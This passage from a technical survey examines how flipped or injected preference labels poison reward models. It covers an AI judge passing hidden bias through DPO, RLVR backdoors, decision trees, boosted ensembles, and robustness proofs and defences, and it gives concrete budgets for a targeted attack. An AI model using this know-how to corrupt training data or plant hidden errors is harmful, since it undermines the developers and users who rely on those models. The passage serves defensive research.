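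Replacing voters with an AI judge creates another route for false preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, judged the lists and preferred the one that this instruction made relatively more likely. The researchers then trained the neutral model with DPO on 30,000 of these comparisons and asked it to choose a favourite animal.

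When the judge was biased towards lions, the trained model favoured lions more than a control model did on 96% of the questions. Reversing the labels cut this to 4%. For cats, the figures were 80% and 2%, but for pandas they were 44% and 28%. Nobody could have found the bias by rechecking individual labels, because nothing about lions makes one list of numbers a better answer than another.

The biased judge supplied every label, so the experiment is far from a small poisoning attack. The judge and the trained model were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers read the judge's preferences from its internal probabilities. When they asked the same judge to state its choice in text, as most AI judges do, the bias did not transfer in the intended direction. A more strongly biased judge produced mixed results. The paper reports that a second round of training can strengthen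 the effect. This happened when the model was trained to imitate the preferred lists, but with DPO the overall effect became weaker.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by poisoning less than 2% of the training data. They left the program that checks answers unchanged and supplied training tasks that led it to reward harmful replies. This differs from preference poisoning because there are no annotators' preference labels to falsify or inspect.

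## What flipped labels do to decision trees

A single label can change every weight in a linear or neural reward model, and so affect the scores of outcomes that have little in common. A decision tree gives one score to each group of outcomes, and a flipped label can change either a group's score or the test that determines which outcomes belong to the group. The number of flips needed for either change depends on how many comparisons involve that part of the tree, and some parts may have very few even in a large dataset.

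### How a tree learns from labels

A classification tree predicts a category, such as spam or not spam. Training starts with all the examples in one group, called the root. The training program tries every available yes-or-no test, such as whether a message contains more than three links, and keeps the one that best separates the labels. It then repeats the search inside each of the two new groups until no test helps or the tree reaches a size limit. The final groups are called leaves, and each leaf predicts its most common label.

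One way to measure separation is entropy. If a share p of a group has a given label, the group's entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a split is the group's entropy minus the average entropy of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.

A reward tree gives each leaf a number instead of a category. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted such trees to comparisons between trajectories, which are recordings of a simulated vehicle or robot over many time steps. They used about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of human work. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined the method and used it to train agents to fly simulated jets. Their program works in four stages:

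1. It estimates a total reward for each trajectory from the comparisons that trajectory won and lost, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It sets each leaf's reward to an average over the trajectories that pass through it.
3. It grows the tree by repeatedly adding the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree orders wrongly.
4. It prunes the tree by removing splits one at a time, then keeps the version with the lowest sum of ordering errors and a penalty for each leaf.

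The second-stage average gives more weight to trajectories that spend more time in the leaf. Suppose one trajectory has an estimated reward of 2 per time step and spends 15 steps in a leaf, while another has a reward of 0.5 per step and spends 5 steps there. The leaf's reward is then (15 × 2 + 5 × 0.5) / 20, or about 1.6.

In the flying tasks, trees with about 20 leaves did nearly as well as neural networks. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and behaviour guided by the true reward scores 100, the agent lost between 4 and 12 points with the median tree and at most 1.4 points with the median network.

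### Flips that change a leaf's value

Suppose a tree has two leaves, A and B, and annotators have made 40 comparisons between an outcome in A and an outcome in B. They preferred the outcome in A 30 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is ln(30/10), or 1.10. Each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, so after k flips the difference is

ln((30 − k) / (10 + k))

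Ten flipped labels produce a tie, and an eleventh makes the difference −0.10. Every outcome in B then scores higher than every outcome in A, including outcomes that no annotator compared.

Suppose there are only four comparisons, and A won three of them. The difference is again 1.10, but one flip produces a tie and two make the difference −1.10. The scores in the two trees are the same, so a reader cannot tell from them that one ordering rests on 40 labels and the other on four. If the four comparisons belong to a dataset of 40,000, two flips change only 0.005% of the labels.

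Flipping a label doesn't change a leaf's value when both outcomes in the comparison fall in that leaf. The tree gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each, regardless of the label. Such a flip matters only if it leads the training program to split the leaf.

In the trees that Bewley and colleagues trained, the number of labels behind each leaf varied widely. One tree was for a task in which a jet chases another aircraft, and one of its leaves contained a single time step from one trajectory. Although the labels were honest, that leaf rewarded the jet for being far from its target, because the trajectory as a whole was the eighth best in the dataset. With 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, each trajectory appears in ten comparisons on average, so only about ten labels bore directly on this leaf.

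Another part of the same tree penalised flying too low and contained 30 time steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory entered this region and the other visited the neighbouring region. The simulated annotator rejected the low-flying trajectory every time. By the two-leaf calculation, an attacker would have to flip 25 of those labels to reverse the order of the two regions.

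A wrong label can also affect several leaves at once, because a trajectory usually passes through more than one. When Bewley and Lecue estimated trajectory rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, they found that a single incorrect label often dramatically reordered the whole ranking. One possible reason is that a trajectory that has won all ten of its comparisons has no best finite score, since raising its score always improves the fit. If one of those labels is flipped, the trajectory has nine wins and one loss, and its best-fitting score is only ln 9, or about 2.2, above its rivals' if they all have the same score.

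Bewley and Lecue therefore switched to a least-squares method, in which flipping a label shifts the estimates by the same amount regardless of the other labels. Bewley and colleagues later returned to the Bradley–Terry model, rescaled its estimates and found that the choice of method made little difference to their results. This finding is about overall performance, so a few well-chosen labels could still have a large effect on the ranking.

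### Flips that change a split

One flipped label can greatly change the information gain of a split when the group of examples is small. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) shows this with a split that sends four positive examples and one negative example to the left, and two positive and four negative examples to the right. The split's information gain is 0.16, but one flip can lower it to 0.05 or raise it to 0.44, depending on which label the attacker flips. In a group 100 times as large with the same proportions, one flip changes the gain by less than 0.002.

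Deep splits are usually the least stable because groups shrink as the tree gets deeper. If every split halves its group, a tree that starts with 1,000 examples has about 31 in each group after five levels of splits.

A rule that counts errors, like the one in the third stage above, shows the effect on an attacker's budget most clearly. Suppose the best test for a split gets 10% of a group's labels wrong and the next best gets 12% wrong. If the attacker flips a label that the best test got right and the other got wrong, the best test gains an error and the other loses one. In a group of 1,000, the two tests start with 100 and 120 errors, so the attacker needs 11 flips to change the split. In a group of 50, they start with 5 and 6 errors, so one flip is enough.

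If flipped labels change a split near the root, the program must rebuild everything below it, and many predictions may change. A split deep in the tree affects only the few outcomes that reach it, so changing it lowers clean accuracy only slightly. The deep splits, which are the easiest to change, are therefore also the most useful to an attacker who wants a targeted reward error.

Calzavara and colleagues found that the pattern varies between datasets. For each training example, they identified the first group on its path through the tree whose split would change if they flipped that example's label. On two of their four datasets, this group held less than half of the training data for over 60% of examples. On a wine dataset, this was true for fewer than 30% of examples, which suggests that single flips there often changed a split at or near the root.

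### An attack on random forests

Timber, Calzavara and colleagues' label-flipping attack, tries different flips, retrains only the part of the tree that each flip affects, and keeps the flips that most reduce accuracy. A faster variant accepts the first flip it finds that reduces accuracy at all. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, which is more than a paid annotator would normally know.

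The researchers tested both versions on random forests, which combine the votes of many separately trained trees. The data came from four public tables: Musk2 (molecules), Wine, Spambase (emails) and Breast Cancer. The attacker could flip between 1% and 10% of the training labels, only from positive to negative.

The next table gives F1 scores when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the model finds, and 1 is a perfect score. The last two columns give the scores after the researchers applied a defence to the poisoned data.

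| Dataset | Attack | Honest labels | Poisoned labels | With relabelling | With bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Timber | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Musk2 | Faster variant | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | Timber | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Wine | Faster variant | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | Timber | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | Faster variant | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
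| Breast Cancer | Timber | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Breast Cancer | Faster variant | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Class imbalance helps explain the fall from 0.88 to 0.34 on Musk2. Only 15% of its examples are positive, so an attacker who flips 10% of all labels, choosing only positive ones, reverses about two thirds of the positive class. Flipping the same share of labels reverses 40% of the positive examples in Wine and about a quarter in Spambase, where the damage was smaller. Accuracy on Musk2 fell only from 96% to 88%, but a model that always predicted "negative" would score about 85%.

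Carefully choosing which labels to flip mattered. The better of two simpler attacks, which used no information about the model, reduced F1 on Musk2 only to 0.49. The researchers left random flips out of their comparison because those flips did so little damage.

### The two defences

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed relabelling in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. For each training example, the program finds the most similar examples, and if enough of them share a label, it gives the example that label too. This works when the examples most similar to a flipped one have honest labels that differ from its own. In their tests on linear classifiers with 100 training examples, relabelling almost completely repaired the damage from flipping 20% of the labels.

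Relabelling helped the forest trained on Musk2 much less. One likely reason is that the attacker had flipped most of the positive examples, so a flipped example's nearest neighbours were often flipped too. A targeted attack on a reward model could create the same problem with far fewer flips, because it concentrates them on similar comparisons.

Bagging trains many models on small parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so a few false labels affect only some of the models. Averaged over the eight cases, each defence raised F1 by 0.15 and left it 0.16 or 0.17 below the score with honest labels. Bagging undid all the damage from Timber on Breast Cancer, but a tree with a single split already scores 0.95 on those data, so the classes are unusually easy to separate. Calzavara and colleagues also tuned each defence for the best F1 on validation data, so a developer with less time for tuning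 might do worse.

All these results concern general damage to classifiers, and the attack flips the labels of single examples, not preferences between two outcomes. We therefore cannot infer from an F1 of 0.34 how many flips it would take to promote one product without changing other scores. Calzavara and colleagues leave targeted attacks on tree ensembles to future work and say their method does not extend easily to boosted ensembles, where each tree depends on the ones before it.

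### Proving that a prediction cannot change

A failed attack shows only that one method did not work. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a program that can prove that no attack within a given budget would change a particular prediction.

The attacker adds up to n training examples, and the defender does not know which ones. The honest dataset could be any version of the data with up to n examples removed. In the paper's small example, a tree learns to classify numbers as white or black from 13 training examples, up to two of which may be false. Checking every possibility means training 92 trees. With 1,000 examples and up to ten false ones, it would mean training about 10²³.

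Antidote instead calculates the best and worst scores that each possible split could have after any allowed removal, and it keeps every split that might be the best. It then follows the example in question down the tree and calculates the range of label shares in the leaf. In the illustration, the best split sends numbers up to 10 to a leaf with seven white examples and two black ones, and it remains a best split whichever two examples the program removes. The white share is 5/7, or 71%, if both removed examples are white, and 100% if both are black. White is the majority in either case, so the prediction for the number 5 cannot change.

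The researchers also tested Antidote on trees that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, trained on 13,007 images. For trees with two levels of splits, it proved that injecting 64 images, about 0.5% of the data, could not change the prediction for 38 of 100 test images. For one test image, it proved the same for 192 injected images, about 1.5%.

Deeper trees took much longer to check. On a black-and-white version of the images, one proof against 64 injected images took an average of half a second with two levels of splits and 933 seconds with four. But extra depth can make a tree more stable. On a small dataset of iris flowers, a tree with one split had a leaf that two species shared equally, so a single example could decide the leaf's prediction. A second level of splits separated the two species and removed this weakness.

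Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the method to label flips. If c of the n labels in a leaf agree and the attacker can flip up to l labels, the share that agree lies between

(c − l)/n and (c + l)/n

with limits at 0 and 1. For a leaf where 30 of 40 labels agree, nine flips leave at least 21 in agreement, so the prediction is safe. Ten flips could produce a tie, as in the two-leaf example. Where three of four labels agree, one flip is enough to rule out a proof.

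The table shows the percentage of test predictions that the extended program proved safe for each share of training labels the attacker could flip. The trees had one or two levels of splits.

| Dataset | Training examples | 0.05% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 100 | 88 | 70 | 38 |
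| Adult Income | 32,561 | 95.8 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 4,629 | 81.9 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

Meyer and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how well the first split separates the labels. The separation is worst in COMPAS, where honest examples with similar features often have different labels and a few flips can change the majority. The sudden fall for Drug Consumption probably has another cause. That tree has only one split, so most test examples share a leaf and lose their proofs together.

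Predictions were harder to prove safe against flipped labels than against injected examples. On Drug Consumption, the program proved 85.1% of predictions safe when the attacker could add 1% more examples, but only 7.1% when the attacker could flip 1% of the labels. As in the linear backdoor example, one flip has the effect of two changes, because it removes an example of one label and adds an example of another.

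A prediction without a proof may still withstand an attack, because the program's ranges can be wider than the changes an attacker could cause. The researchers altered the training data at random and found changes that reversed some unproved predictions, but many others remained undecided. A proved prediction can still be wrong, since a tree can make the same error with or without the attack.

### From classification trees to reward trees

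Neither the attack nor the proofs used preference comparisons, so their numbers do not apply directly to reward trees. Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees with wrong preference labels, but only random ones. They made a simulated annotator err at different rates and saw no significant loss of performance until about 20% of its labels were wrong. Neural reward models were about as robust to these errors as the trees.

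An attacker would not necessarily have to flip 20% of the labels. The simulated mistakes followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, so they fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. Random mistakes also partly cancel. If 20% of the labels in the two-leaf example were wrong at random, A would lose about six of its 30 wins and gain about two of B's ten, so it would still lead by about 26 to 14. An attacker can instead direct every flip at the same leaf. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, reversing a leaf based on four of them takes two flipped labels, or 0.2% of the total.

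Pruning makes it harder to add a branch for a planted error. Bewley and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. If a developer applies that penalty to the share of comparisons that the tree orders wrongly, an extra leaf is kept only when it corrects more than 0.5% of them. To create such a leaf, an attacker would need at least six injected comparisons in a dataset of 1,000 and at least 51 in a dataset of 10,000. The number grows with the dataset for the same reason as in the linear model with a fixed penalty and an averaged loss. But pruning does not protect a leaf that unpoisoned data have already created, and it did not remove the leaf that contained a single time step.

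A tree also cannot respond to a trigger that its features do not record. Bewley and colleagues' trees could split only on 30 measurements, such as altitude and distance, whereas Rando and Tramèr's neural reward models learned to recognise a new string of characters. An attacker might still build a trigger from unusual recorded values, such as altitudes that ordinary trajectories never reach.

Proofs like Meyer and colleagues' would be easiest to adapt to reward trees that set leaf values directly from wins and losses. In Bewley and colleagues' method, one flipped label can change a trajectory's estimated reward, which can then change the value of every leaf the trajectory visits, so the program would also have to calculate ranges for those estimates.

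A developer could also require a minimum number of comparisons for each leaf. In the two-leaf example, an attacker would need 11 flips instead of two if the minimum were 40. However, the reward function would be coarser. In Bewley and colleagues' chasing task, the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, but their best tree made no split below 43.3, possibly because too few comparisons distinguished shorter distances. A higher minimum would remove more of these fine distinctions.

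## What flipped labels do to boosted ensembles

In a single tree, a flipped label affects one leaf or the branch below one split. In a boosted ensemble, each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it, so one flip can affect every later tree. Flipped labels also gain influence as training goes on, because once the ensemble fits most of the correctly labeled comparisons, the flipped ones are among the few errors left to correct.

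### How boosting fits a reward to comparisons

A boosting program starts by giving every outcome the same score. For each comparison, it calculates p, the probability that the current scores assign to the recorded result. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the comparison pulls the winner's score up and the loser's score down, each with strength 1 − p. The program then fits a small tree that groups outcomes with similar pulls, adds the tree's values to the scores, recalculates every p and repeats.

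Each leaf of the new tree needs a value. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, give the usual formula, which for comparisons becomes

leaf value = η × (sum of pulls) / (sum of p(1 − p) + λ)

Both sums count an outcome once for each comparison it appears in. The learning rate η shrinks each tree's contribution, and λ penalises large leaf values. If the winner and loser of a comparison fall in the same leaf, their opposing pulls on the leaf's value cancel, though a later tree may separate them.

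### Why a false label gains influence

Suppose the ensemble has learned to score one outcome 3 points above another. The margin is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, so it is +3 for an unflipped label on that pair and −3 for a flipped one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, which is a logistic loss, the gradient has magnitude 0.047 for the unflipped label and 0.953 for the flipped one, about 20 times as large.

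AdaBoost, an early boosting method, instead uses an exponential loss, which gives a label with margin m a weight of e^−m. At margins of 3 and −3, the weights are 0.05 and 20.1, a ratio of about 403 to 1. The exponential weight also has no upper limit, whereas the logistic weight never exceeds 1. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses this difference to explain why logistic boosting withstands wrong labels much better than AdaBoost.

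In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons with ten flipped labels, the false labels account for 1% of the total gradient magnitude at the start of training. Once the ensemble scores the better outcome 3 points higher in every pair, they account for 17% under the logistic loss and 80% under the exponential loss. AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, so it would fit the next tree largely to the false labels.

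Some developers also let annotators rate how strong a preference is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a scaled version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each comparison's loss by this rating. At a margin of −3, the loss is 3.05 for a slight preference and 9.15 for a strong one. The rationale is that people make fewer mistakes when one reply is clearly better. But a dishonest annotator can claim a strong preference every time, which would give each false label three times the weight of a slight preference.

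### What the training settings change

Suppose a leaf has 20 labels, all naming the outcome in the leaf as the winner, and every p is 0.5. The pulls add up to 10 and the values of p(1 − p) to 5. With λ = 1, the leaf value before the learning rate, called the Newton step, is 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67. Flipping three of the labels reduces the sum of the pulls to 7 and the step to 1.17, and flipping ten reduces both to zero.

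So far this is like the single tree, where the attacker had to match the honest labels in the leaf. But later trees in a boosted ensemble can separate the three flipped comparisons from the other 17 and give their outcomes lower scores.

How quickly this happens depends on the penalty λ and the learning rate. Suppose a flipped label has a margin of −3, its recorded winner appears in no other comparison, every new tree puts that outcome in a leaf of its own, and the other outcome's score stays fixed. Without a penalty, the first Newton step would be about 21, far more than the 3 needed to reverse the order. With λ = 1, the first step is 0.91, and reversing the order takes about 46 trees at a learning rate of 0.1 or about 15 at 0.3.

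The penalty λ only delays the error. In the linear backdoor example, it applied to the total weight, so the attacker needed about 6λ false labels to produce a tie. Here it applies to each tree separately, and the ensemble can keep adding trees, so a single false label can eventually produce the error if no honest label contradicts it.

Stopping early can prevent this, but developers usually stop when accuracy on held-out comparisons no longer improves. A targeted error barely affects that accuracy, so training continues as long as new trees improve the scores of other outcomes. A lower learning rate offers little protection by itself, because developers usually compensate by adding more trees.

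A minimum leaf size is more useful. If every leaf must contain at least 20 labels, a single flipped label shares its leaf with at least 19 others. If those 19 are unflipped and identical, the leaf's total score settles at ln 19, or about 2.9, and the flipped label has little effect. However, leaves in different trees can overlap, so the sum of several trees can give a separate score to a group of outcomes smaller than any single leaf. The rule therefore protects an ensemble less than it protects a single tree.

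### Random noise and the choice of base model

AdaBoost and logistic boosting both use convex losses, in which a label's influence on training never weakens as its margin becomes more negative. Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that this can ruin a classifier even when the wrong labels are random. For any noise rate between zero and one half, and any loss in a broad convex family, they constructed a dataset on which training with correct labels gives a perfect classifier, but training with noisy labels gives one no better than a coin flip. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, a form of logistic boosting, among those the theorem covers.

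Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, describe the dataset. It has two features and four examples, all with positive labels:

(1, 0), (γ, −γ), (γ, −γ) and (γ, 5γ)

where γ is a small number. The classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts "positive" if the weighted sum is above zero. With honest labels, a positive weight on the first feature alone classifies everything correctly.

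When γ is 0.01 and one label in 11 is flipped at random, minimising the expected logistic loss gives weights of about 2.4 and 19.3. The four scores are then 2.4, −0.17, −0.17 and 0.99, so the classifier gets half of the examples wrong. A large first weight would produce a high loss on the copies of the first example with flipped labels, so training keeps that weight small. It then raises the second weight to fit the fourth example, which pushes the scores of the two middle examples below zero.

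Mansour and colleagues argue that the class of models causes this failure, and that neither boosting nor convexity is enough to cause it. A linear classifier cannot change the score of one example without affecting the others, but a decision tree can. If a share s of the honest labels in a leaf are positive and noise flips each label with probability q, the expected share becomes

q + (1 − 2q)s

If each label is flipped with the same probability, below one half, the expected majority label in a leaf stays the same, so the leaf's prediction does not change. On Long and Servedio's data, Mansour and colleagues found that linear classifiers failed with four different losses, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions. They grew single trees with a boosting procedure, so the experiment does not show how an ensemble of hundreds of trees would behave.

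Neither result shows how many labels an attacker would need to flip if they could choose which ones. Long and Servedio's theorem shows that random errors can do great harm on an artificial dataset, but not that they usually do. The reply assumes that noise affects every leaf at the same rate and that the training data cover every possible input. If a leaf has ten labels that all agree, random flips at a rate of 10% will almost never change its majority, but an attacker can change it by flipping six of the labels, which is 0.6% of a dataset of 1,000.

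Another remedy is a nonconvex loss that levels off when the ensemble's prediction is far from the label, so that training eventually ignores badly wrong labels. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support this for random noise. But if the ensemble has already learned an error, the same loss would make training ignore the correct labels that contradict it.

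### Measured attacks on boosted trees

Most poisoning experiments on boosted trees concern backdoors in classifiers. The attacker usually plants a trigger by changing some features in a small share of the training rows, then makes the same changes to new inputs.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) attacked LightGBM, a boosting program, using 600,000 examples of harmful and harmless software. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested similar attacks on LightGBM in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, using data from 2018 and 2024. In both studies, the poisoned rows kept their correct labels. *CatBack* (2025) also changed the labels, and attacked XGBoost, another boosting program, on five datasets, including census records and card fraud. Pleiter and colleagues (2023) also tested XGBoost in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers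 for Tabular Data*.

The table gives success rates with 1% of the training data poisoned. It includes results for one of Utomo and colleagues' attacks on both datasets.

| Study | Setting | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* | LightGBM, 6,000 poisoned rows | Over 97% |
| Utomo and colleagues | LightGBM, 2018 data, random rows | 78% |
| Utomo and colleagues | LightGBM, 2018 data, selected rows | 98% |
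| Utomo and colleagues | LightGBM, 2024 data, random rows | 16% |
| Utomo and colleagues | LightGBM, 2024 data, selected rows | 99% |
| *CatBack* | XGBoost, five datasets | 94–100% |
| Pleiter and colleagues | XGBoost, particle-physics data | 96% |

The particle-physics result was one of Pleiter and colleagues' weaker ones; most of their attacks on XGBoost reached 100% success at very low poisoning rates. In the 2020 malware study, poisoning 0.25% of the data, or 1,500 rows, was enough to make LightGBM worse than guessing on malware with the trigger, while its accuracy on the clean test set changed by less than 0.1% on average. Clean accuracy hardly changed in *CatBack* either.

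The success rates in *CatBack* may not be due entirely to poisoning, because the trigger was designed to push a neural network towards the attacker's answer. But *CatBack* also tested a trigger with random values, which had a success rate of at least 99.7% on XGBoost in all five datasets when 2% of the data was poisoned. Poisoning was therefore enough to plant a backdoor without a carefully designed trigger.

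Boosted trees were not consistently safer than neural networks. The neural network in the 2020 study was generally harder to attack than LightGBM, and in *CatBack*, XGBoost was usually at least as vulnerable as one of the networks. Some triggers may be easy for trees to learn because a single split can detect an unusual value in one feature.

These budgets do not show how many label flips an attacker would need, because every attacker in the table could change the features. In preference learning, the nearest equivalent to such an attacker is someone who supplies the outcomes that annotators compare.

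In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten models to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families. They changed only the training labels, flipping between 10% and 100% of them at random. XGBoost, LightGBM and an older form of gradient boosting all started at about 98% accuracy or higher, but XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy much faster than the older form. The older form was about as robust as a simple neural network, while XGBoost and LightGBM were only slightly more robust than a random forest. One possible reason is that the programs grew trees of different sizes, since larger trees can isolate more of the flipped labels.

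High tolerance for random flips among seven families is also weak evidence that a model would tolerate flipped preference labels. A support vector machine lost almost no accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other six families, the correct family would remain the most common label until about 86% had been flipped. A comparison has only two possible winners, so false labels become the majority once more than 50% are flipped.

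### The nearest test on preference rewards

No published experiment appears to have tested deliberately chosen label flips against a boosted reward model. The closest experiment, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), used random errors. They trained LightGBM and neural reward models on 40,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, labelled by a separate reward model. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong, mostly on pairs of similar quality. They then used each trained model to choose the best of 500 replies to each new prompt.

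A boosting program can use the pulls described above to train on the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues say that the loss's paired structure rules out models other than neural networks, and they used it only with a neural network. They trained LightGBM instead as a classifier that predicts whether a reply won or lost without information about its opponent, and used the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

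The Bradley–Terry network did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost more performance as the error rate rose. The classifiers included a neural network as well as LightGBM, so their resistance to label errors seems to come from how they used the labels rather than from boosting.

Another weakness of training a classifier this way is that a reply's score depends on which other replies it is compared with. Someone who chooses the pairs could lower a good reply's score by always pairing it with better ones, without falsifying any labels.

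### Following a prediction back to its labels

Finding the most harmful flips in a boosted ensemble takes a lot of computation, both for attackers and for developers who want to test their own models. Timber, the attack on random forests, saves time by retraining only the part of a tree that a flip affects. Calzavara and colleagues explain that this fails for boosting because a flip chosen to damage the fiftieth tree also changes the labels used to train the first 49. Those trees may then leave different errors for the fiftieth to correct, so it may no longer resemble the tree the attacker set out to damage.

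The same chain of effects makes it hard to trace a wrong score back to the labels that caused it. A label changes the value of one leaf, which changes the errors of every example in that leaf, which changes other leaves in the next tree. Brophy and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating a training example's influence, using 22 datasets and four boosting programs. Some methods recalculate every leaf value while keeping the splits fixed. Their own method, BoostIn, leaves out this chain. It uses only the trees in which the training example and the prediction being investigated share a leaf, estimates how much the example changed that leaf's value, and adds up the effects on the prediction's loss.

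BoostIn was more than 10,000 times as fast as an earlier method that follows the chain, and it did as well or better in most tests. It did worst when the researchers changed 0.1% to 2% of the training labels to alter one prediction, the test closest to a targeted attack. Recalculating the leaf values worked best in that test, and two methods based on how often examples share leaves also beat BoostIn.

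Retraining without each example in turn, the most obvious approach, did poorly at finding groups of influential examples. It correctly identified the single most influential example, but removing the two examples it ranked highest changed the prediction less on average than removing only the first. Deleting one example can alter the splits in ways that deleting another then undoes. This matters for poisoning because a planted error usually depends on several labels, and removing one of them may have little effect while the others remain.

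The researchers also flipped 40% of the labels at random and measured how many of them each method found when a person checked between 5% and 30% of the data. BoostIn ranked slightly ahead of checking the labels with the highest loss, but the two found similar numbers.

Both would probably do worse against a successful targeted attack, because a false label no longer has a high loss once the ensemble has fitted it. In the earlier example, the loss falls from 3.05 to 0.69 by the time the two outcomes tie, and it keeps falling as the error grows. A developer who ranks labels by loss should therefore do so early in training as well as at the end.

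BoostIn can miss false labels for a different reason. When used to find mislabelled data, it summed each label's influence on a set of validation examples, so false labels will not appear harmful if none of those examples resembles the attacker's target. A developer who already knows that a score is wrong can trace it directly. For a reward model, though, the developer would first have to adapt the method to comparisons, because each label affects the leaves of two outcomes.

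## Whether readable models make planted errors easier to find

A developer can trace a wrong score back to its labels only after somebody notices that the score is wrong. If people can read the model's rule, a reviewer might notice the error without guessing which product, prompt or trigger to test. This works only if the model's features can express the error, the error appears in the readable rule, and a reviewer looks at that part of the rule and recognises it as wrong.

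### The four conditions in three models

Suppose an online shop ranks laundry detergents with a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons. In 20 honest comparisons, a fragrance-free detergent rated below 3.5 stars is compared with a better-rated product, and it wins five times. From these, the Bradley–Terry model scores such detergents ln(15/5), or 1.10, below the better-rated products. Another 1,950 honest comparisons don't involve them. A seller injected the remaining 30, and the fragrance-free detergents win them all. With these included, they win 35 of 50 comparisons and score ln(35/15), or 0.85, above the better-rated products.

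| Condition | Tree with 8 leaves | 500 trees with 8 leaves each | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features can express the error | If the shop records fragrance and rating | If the shop records fragrance and rating | Yes, even if only the product description mentions fragrance |
| The error appears in a readable rule | Yes, as one branch | Only in small pieces | No |
| A reviewer looks at it | Within minutes | If they plot the right features | If they test the right products |
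| The reviewer recognises it as wrong | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

If the shop doesn't record fragrance, the tree can't have a separate branch for these detergents. The false labels are then grouped with the honest labels on all poorly rated detergents, which may outweigh them and prevent the planted error. But the reviewer also can't see from the tree that anybody tried to plant it.

The ensemble has 4,000 leaves. The injected comparisons shift the detergents' relative score by 1.95, and if 100 trees share this equally, each contributes about 0.02, so a reviewer could understand every leaf and still see nothing wrong. Plotting the ensemble's total score against fragrance and rating would be more useful. But 30 recorded features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and an error can depend on any of them.

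The developer could limit every tree to a single split. The 500 trees would then add up to 30 curves to plot, one per feature. Such an ensemble can't single out detergents that are both fragrance-free and poorly rated, so the seller would have to promote all fragrance-free detergents and outweigh a larger number of honest comparisons.

A reward model can have a simple formula and still be hard to read. Wu and colleagues' linear reward model resisted flipped preference labels better than their neural network did, but it would fail the second condition because it uses BERT features.

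Since all four conditions have to hold, the chance of finding an error can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition. If reviewers recognise only a third of the planted branches they read, a more readable model can't raise detection above a third.

### What people miss when they can see the workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best evidence on the last two conditions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

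The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The cause was clear from the weights, but in three of the experiments, people who could see them corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | Smaller corrections |
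| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

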